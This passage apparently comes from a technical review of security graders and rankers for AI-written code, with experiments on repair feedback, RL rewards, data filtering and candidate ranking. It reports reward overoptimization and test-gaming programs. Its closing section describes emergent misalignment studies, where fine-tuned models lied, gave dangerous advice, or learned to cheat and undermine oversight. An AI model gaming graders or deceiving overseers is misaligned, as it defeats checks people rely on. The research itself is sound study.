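Le and colleagues compared FALCON with other graders in two settings, which is the most direct test of whether a better security score means more secure programs. In the repair experiment, GPT-5.4-mini wrote solutions to the 119 CWEval tasks and revised them over five rounds, using feedback from one of four sources: FALCON, CodeQL, a language model that read the source code, or an attacker model that wrote complete security tests, including the expected results. Le and colleagues measured the rate at which solutions were both functional and secure under CWEval's own tests, which were hidden from all four.

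| Feedback | Change in the grader's own score | Change in the held-out rate |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | +33.3 points | +25.2 points |
| CodeQL | +5.0 | +6.7 |
| Model reading source code | +16.0 | 0 |
| Attacker writing full tests | +11.8 | −1.7 |

The model judge's score rose by 16 points, but the held-out rate did not change. This is overoptimization, in which a grader's score rises while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. Some large changes in individual languages also cancelled out. The per-language figures correspond to six more successful tasks in Python, four fewer in C++ and two fewer in Go.

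FALCON's held-out rate rose from 61.34% to 86.55%, a gain of 30 tasks, but its own score overstated the improvement by about eight points. CodeQL's score rose by less than the held-out rate, so its feedback was useful even though it found few problems. The attacker's loss was only two tasks and could easily be chance.

The attacker result suggests that running the code is not enough. The attacker had to predict what a correct program would return, and a wrong prediction could make the coding model break a good program. FALCON avoids this problem because its scripts don't contain expected results.

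FALCON's gains were much smaller on whole repositories. Its feedback raised the share of the 186 SusVibes tasks that met the security criterion by 3 to 5 percentage points, averaged over three harnesses. GPT-5.4, for example, went from 20.25% to 25.27%, so about three-quarters of its tasks still failed the criterion.

### Six security rewards in training

Le and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on the 655 training tasks of SecCodePLT+. Every version had the same test reward and GRPO settings. Only the security half of the reward changed, coming from REAL's static analyzer, SecCodePRM (the trained model that scores code step by step), FALCON, or the average of two of these. The researchers trained each version three times. The table gives the functional-and-secure rate on 164 other tasks, measured with unit and security tests that no reward used.

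| Security reward | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| REAL | 38.75% | 57.13% |
| SecCodePRM | 29.46% | 54.50% |
| REAL and SecCodePRM | 38.01% | 56.89% |
| FALCON | 49.27% | 68.70% |
| FALCON and REAL | 57.25% | 70.87% |
| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 51.95% | 77.26% |

Training reward rose for all six versions. But with the smaller model, the held-out rates for REAL and SecCodePRM eventually fell while their training reward kept rising. REAL scored 10.5 points below FALCON, and SecCodePRM scored 19.8 points below it. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the gaps were 11.6 and 14.2 points.

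SecCodePRM had the lowest score at both sizes. Its high accuracy on PrimeVul's pairs evidently did not carry over to the programs these policies wrote, which fits the suspicion that something had inflated its PrimeVul score.

Adding FALCON to either of the other rewards improved the result by 14 to 23 points, while combining REAL with SecCodePRM did no better than REAL alone. A second grader helps if it flags insecure programs that the first one misses, without adding too many false alarms. REAL and SecCodePRM may miss many of the same faults because both judge the text of a program, whereas FALCON checks what the program does. This explanation is plausible, but Le and colleagues did not measure how much the graders' mistakes overlapped.

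FALCON did well even with fixed attack scripts and full security reward for "no evidence", but Le and colleagues, who ran the comparison, also developed FALCON, and they used two small models from one family and a single dataset. The held-out security tests run the program, as FALCON does, so they may favour a reward based on execution. In REAL's original study, which used REAL's own detector for scoring, training with the detector beat training with security tests. In both studies, the reward most similar to the final measure did best. Le and colleagues' result is still the stronger evidence, because none of the rewards used their held-out tests. An independent team could test the result further by repeating the comparison with larger models and having people review a sample of the programs.

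### Comparison with drawing more programs

Some of the gain from a repair method may come from the extra attempts it gives the model. Kadam (2026) tested this in *Beyond Passing Tests* through a review of 628 studies and new experiments, covering the readability, speed and security of code. The baseline was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes several programs and a ranker picks one. Kadam's ranker relied heavily on analyzer results.

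In the largest comparison, Kadam ran 66 published techniques on one open model, Gemma 4 31B. By point estimate, 51 improved their main target over a single attempt. But only one beat best-of-n by more than the 95% confidence interval, and 22 did worse. If none truly differed from best-of-n, one or two would be expected to beat it by chance.

Kadam also ran ten techniques on four models, giving each technique and the baseline the same number of model calls. Fine-tuning and a loop that returned analyzer alerts to the model beat best-of-n only on the number of problems their own analyzers found. A language model judge rated the loop's code lower on all four models. The security techniques in the larger comparison reduced alerts far more often than they raised the functional-and-secure rate.

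These results match the pattern in FALCON's comparison, and they come from someone who was not promoting a particular grader. They don't show that every technique is useless, since the one open model tested may not suit techniques developed for other models. The review also found that only 70 of the 628 studies had measured any aspect of quality besides the one they set out to improve.

FALCON's repair result needs the same check. Le and colleagues allowed up to five rounds for each of the four kinds of feedback, so extra rounds alone can't explain why FALCON did best. But FALCON also uses model calls to write attacks in each round, and Le and colleagues did not test whether using the same number of calls to generate more candidate programs would have worked as well.

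## Filtering training data and ranking candidate programs

A developer can also use a verdict to select among existing programs, by filtering a training set or by ranking candidates before the user sees one. A grader's mistakes spread less this way than in reinforcement learning, where a policy that earns reward for an insecure program will write more programs like it. But selection can't improve on the best program available. If every candidate is a copy of version C, which has no path check, no filter or ranker can return version D, which has one.

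### What survives a filter

After a compile filter, every surviving program compiles, at least with the toolchain that checked it. This holds however bad the original collection was.

A filter that drops programs with analyzer alerts gives no such guarantee. When Lunghi and colleagues compared Bandit and Semgrep with the security tests of SecEvalPlus, 62.0% of DeepSeek's working programs were insecure. The analyzers flagged 3.5% of the working programs and caught 4.2% of the insecure ones. So out of 1,000 such programs, 620 are insecure, and the filter removes 35 programs, of which 26 are insecure. The insecure share of the survivors is

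$$\frac{620-26}{1000-35} = \frac{594}{965} \approx 61.6\% .$$

The filter has left the share of insecure programs almost unchanged. The analyzers would have to catch about 73% of the insecure programs, with the same false alarm rate, to halve that share.

The next table shows the same calculation for all three benchmarks in that study, using whole-number counts reconstructed from the reported percentages. The SecEvalPlus result is 61.5% in the table, which differs from the result above because the percentages used there are rounded.

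| Benchmark | Working programs | Insecure before | Programs removed | Insecure after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 347 | 62.0% | 12 | 61.5% |
| BaxBench | 166 | 41.0% | 57 | 42.2% |
| RiskyPy | 211 | 45.5% | 189 | 27.3% |

On BaxBench, the filter would discard a third of the programs and leave a slightly worse collection. On RiskyPy, it would improve the collection but leave only 22 programs, discarding 99 of the 115 secure programs.

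Test filters have the same weakness in milder form, as the wrong fixes in SWE-smith's test-filtered training data showed.

### Parsing and linting a training corpus

Developers also filter the much larger collections of public code used to train models before fine-tuning. In *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of each filtering step. They started with about 41 million Python files from The Stack v2, a public code collection, and dropped the 9.7% that Python 3.10 could not compile. They then ran Pylint, a linter (a static analyzer that mainly checks style and likely mistakes) that gives each file a score of up to 10. Dropping files that scored below 7 removed another 34.3%.

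For each version of the data, they continued training Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on about 50 billion tokens, 16% of them code. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt. HumanEval+ has the same problems as HumanEval but more tests.

| Python data | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| unfiltered | 36.89 | 31.40 |
| files that parse | 37.87 | 31.10 |
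| files that parse and pass Pylint | 39.45 | 33.17 |
| the same, also filtered by a language model's score | 39.51 | 34.02 |
| files that parse and pass Pylint, rewritten for style | 48.60 | 41.10 |
| the same, rewritten again to be self-contained and efficient | 53.96 | 48.05 |

Removing files that don't parse made no clear difference on its own, which is unsurprising because nine in ten files already parsed. A one-point gain on HumanEval is fewer than two of its 164 problems, and the HumanEval+ score fell slightly. Filtering with Pylint added about two points. Both filters need little compute and run on ordinary processors, while scoring the files with a 70-billion-parameter language model took about 19,500 H100 GPU-hours and gained less than one point.

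*daVinci-LLM* (2026) reports a similar result at ten times the scale (500 billion tokens). Filtering by a large model's quality score gave consistent but modest gains over filtering by fixed rules, with almost no gain on HumanEval.

Rewriting helped far more than any filter. But the same 70-billion-parameter model did the rewriting, so the new files also contain some of that model's programming knowledge. Fujii and colleagues also left out MBPP, a benchmark on which rewriting lowered the score. Its tests call functions by unconventional names such as `is_Power_Of_Two`, but the model trained on rewritten code tended to use conventional names instead, so the calls failed.

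The strictness of a compile filter depends on the language. *CodeForge-MA* (2026) describes a filter that only parses Python samples but runs the real compiler on Java and Rust, so a misspelt variable name excludes a Rust sample but not a Python one. The published ablation removes the whole data pipeline, so it doesn't show what this filter contributed.

None of these studies measured security. Pylint has no rule against path traversal, so it would keep C as readily as D.

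### Ranking by tests and by agreement

The simplest ranker runs every candidate on the same tests and returns the one that passes the most. It needs tests and code that runs on its own. If a language model writes the tests, a common way to check them is to see whether generated programs pass. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) criticizes this check as circular because it can leave brittle or wrong tests in place.

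Another approach, which needs no expected answers, runs all the candidates on the same inputs, groups those that give the same outputs, and picks a program from the largest group. It assumes that correct programs agree while wrong ones fail in different ways. This is reasonable for arithmetic mistakes, but not for errors such as omitting a check that most programmers forget.

Suppose a model writes twenty file-reading functions: twelve copies of C, five of D and three of E, which always returns an empty string. Given `march.txt`, C and D return the same output, so the largest group has 17 members, and a random pick from it is D 29% of the time. If the hostile input `../config/keys.txt` is added, C returns the keys and D raises an error. This exposes the fault in C, but C now forms the largest group and is always picked, because the vote treats the most common output as correct.

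### Trained rankers

Early trained rankers, from about 2022 and 2023, predicted verdicts without compiling or running the programs. CompCoder's discriminator predicted whether a program would compile, and other rankers predicted whether it would pass its tests. Most of the programs were short, self-contained Python, which a developer can easily run.

Newer reward models score properties that are harder to test. Paul and colleagues trained a family of them, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, to judge correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security. The training data has more than 350,000 pairs of programs in which one is better on a stated criterion. Many pairs are the code before and after a change on GitHub, such as a security fix. For each pair, training lowers

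$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{better}} - r_{\text{worse}}),$$

where $r$ is the model's score for a program and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a probability. The prompt can name the criterion, so the same model can give a program separate scores for correctness and security.

The next table shows how often several reward models preferred the right program in each pair, in percent. Guessing would score 50.

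| Reward model | Correctness | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Themis, 32 billion parameters | 94.27 | 94.55 |
| Themis, 8 billion | 91.75 | 93.34 |
| Athene, 70 billion | 87.69 | 78.30 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion | 87.25 | 74.97 |
| CodeScaler, 8 billion | 87.42 | 73.26 |
| AceCodeRM, 32 billion | 73.67 | 49.55 |

AceCodeRM, a ranker built for code, did no better than chance on security. A version of the 8-billion-parameter Themis model trained only on correctness pairs scored 75.58% on security, close to the other models of its size. Learning which programs work therefore helped the model somewhat in judging which are safer, but it needed security examples to do much better.

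The test favours Themis because 769 of its 991 security pairs come from GitHub changes that Paul and colleagues collected in the same way as their training data, although from other repositories and later years. The pairs also compare faulty code with its repair, so a ranker could do well by preferring the version with more checks. That preference would be less useful for ranking twenty candidates that all lack the same check.

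Accuracy on pairs also poorly predicts how well a model ranks a longer list. Paul and colleagues had several models rank 40 solutions to each of a set of competition problems, and measured how well they placed correct solutions in the top ten. On Python, the largest Themis model scored 97.44% and Athene 29.34%, although Athene had judged nearly 88% of the correctness pairs correctly. This experiment measured only correctness, so Themis's security score remains untested for choosing among many candidates.

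Yu and colleagues found that ranking programs with SecCodePRM worked better on CWEval than ranking them by the model's own probabilities, whether the system returned the top one, three or five programs. SecCodePRM also picked working programs more often.

### Five programs in three orders

A ranker that uses several verdicts also needs a rule for combining them. Suppose the candidates are the five versions of the file-reading function, the tests are the two ordinary ones (a whole file and a missing file), and the security grader makes no mistakes. A doesn't parse, B passes only one test because it returns only the first line of a file, and E fails both tests.

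One rule sorts programs by whether they compile and then by how many tests they pass. Another takes a weighted sum of the verdicts, using Sijwali and Saha's weights of 0.6 for function and 0.4 for security, with the share of tests passed as the functional score. D then scores 1, B 0.7, C 0.6 and E 0.4. A also scores 0.4 if a program that doesn't parse counts as free of alerts, as it did in Sijwali and Saha's pipeline. The third rule runs the security check only on programs that pass every test, and only programs that pass both can be returned.

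| Rule | Ranking | Choice if D is missing |
|---|---|---|
| compile check, then tests | C and D tie, then B, E, A | C |
| weighted sum | D, B, C, then A and E tie | B |
| security gate after tests | D only | nothing |

The rules differ most when no candidate is good enough. Sorting by tests returns a function that leaks files, and the weighted sum returns one that loses most of every report. The gate returns nothing, so the system can draw more candidates or tell the user it has failed. For code that strangers can reach, reporting failure is usually better than returning either program. A user who wants a draft for a private script might prefer C.

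The gate also saves computing time, because a slow security grader has to check only working programs. But the gate depends entirely on that grader.

### Unknown verdicts

Some programs get no security verdict. An analyzer may not support the language, or every attack script may fail before it reaches the code. Counting these programs as secure favours code that the grader can't examine, while counting them as insecure discards good programs because of faults in the grader.

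A ranker can instead use the probability that each program is secure. In the earlier example, 40% of programs are insecure, and an attack search finds half of those without false alarms. A program that survives the search is therefore 75% likely to be secure, and a flagged program is certainly insecure. A program that the search couldn't test stays at 60%, provided that the reason for the failure has nothing to do with security. "Unknown" therefore belongs between "secure" and "insecure", and close to "secure" when the grader is weak. If the search found 90% of insecure programs, a surviving program would be about 94% likely to be secure, while an untested one would stay at 60%.

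FALCON's training rule treats unknown programs as secure so that the policy does not learn needless defences. Ranking doesn't change the model, so a ranker can put an unknown program second without teaching the model those defences. It can also test unknown programs further, for example by writing new attack scripts for those that pass all their tests.

Dropping every unknown program would remove all the code in languages the analyzer doesn't cover, even if the training corpus seems large enough to lose many programs.

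### Picking the best of many

Drawing more candidates raises the chance that at least one is good. It also raises the chance that at least one is bad in a way that the ranker likes. Suppose one candidate in a hundred returns the expected text for `march.txt` and raises `FileNotFoundError` for any other name. It passes both visible tests, and since it never opens a file, a security grader has nothing to flag. If the ranker puts such a program first whenever one appears, the chance that it wins among $n$ candidates is

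$$1 - 0.99^n ,$$

which is 1% for one candidate, 10% for ten, 33% for forty and 63% for a hundred. A rare mistake becomes the usual result, although neither the model nor the ranker has changed. Running the same ranker again would not expose the error, so finding it requires a check of a different kind, such as tests that the ranker has not used.

Kadam found a possible case. With the analyzer-weighted ranker described earlier, two models from Google's Gemma family passed fewer hidden tests as the number of samples grew. The cause is uncertain, and the loss may be specific to HumanEval+, an old benchmark that was probably in the models' training data. On problems from programming contests held after the models were trained, no technique changed correctness by more than the margin of error.

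Ranking a moderate number of samples was still useful. When each method was given four, eight or sixteen model calls, picking the best of several samples matched or beat self-criticism, planning and several other techniques in at least 13 of 16 comparisons on measures the ranker did not use.

### Insecure code that stays in the training data

Insecure code left in training data teaches a model to write more of it. It can also make the model behave badly in conversations that have nothing to do with code, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues found this effect in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 Python requests whose answers contained vulnerabilities that the user had not asked for and the answer did not mention. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous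 medical advice.

The original experiment had two controls, and neither produced broad misalignment. One used secure answers to the same requests. The other kept the insecure answers but had the user ask for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Betley and colleagues proposed that supplying vulnerable code suggests bad intentions when the user isn't told about the vulnerability, but not when the user asked for it for a class. A security grader that reads only the code would give both insecure datasets the same verdict.

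Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), and correct code again did not cause it. They also produced it with reinforcement learning, by rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for bad answers in areas that included insecure code. The reward was a number, so this training did not need examples written by a misaligned model. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks deceived people and undermined oversight more often, but did not become broadly misaligned.

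The effect appears in only some models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o. They also trained 12 open models twice each, and the effect appeared in both runs for only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, and in one run for three others. The affected models were mostly large, and alignment also fell in all four large models tested in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026). But smaller models can be affected too. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Coder, with 32 billion parameters, was one of the two most affected models in the original study.

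The rate of misaligned answers also depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the original study's best-known figure, 20%, came from eight questions its researchers picked afterwards for their interesting results. On the 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

The models in these runs were trained to write insecure code, and misalignment appeared late in training, after they had mostly learned the task. Stopping early avoided misalignment in five of seven affected runs while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned. However, a model stopped early still writes vulnerable programs, because that is the task it learned.

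Wang and colleagues reported that 200 benign examples were enough to suppress the misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues later showed that a model can pass the usual eight questions and still misbehave when a question resembles its training data. They mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and asked the eight questions with and without a cue resembling the training data. Without the cue, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. The next table shows the rates with the cue.

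| Training data | Cue | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% conversation | answer as a Python string | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% conversation | answer as a Python string | 25.0% | 43.3% |
| insecure code requested for teaching | question mentions a class | 0.3% | 7.1% |

Some misalignment remained even when only 5% of the data was insecure code. The last row also weakens the original control, because a stated educational purpose did not fully prevent misalignment in GPT-4.1. Training on benign conversations afterwards worked better than mixing them in. After 10,000 examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when the cue was present.

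An analyzer filter could easily leave more than 5% insecure code in the training data, since it left more than 61% in the SecEvalPlus calculation. But these experiments don't show that such data would misalign a model, because their insecure answers were deliberately harmful, while the insecure programs a filter misses mostly contain ordinary mistakes. Wang and colleagues found that natural data written by people caused broad misalignment only when the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned one had become slightly incoherent. A direct test would be to fine-tune a large model on working programs that had passed an analyzer and ask it the same questions with and without a coding cue.
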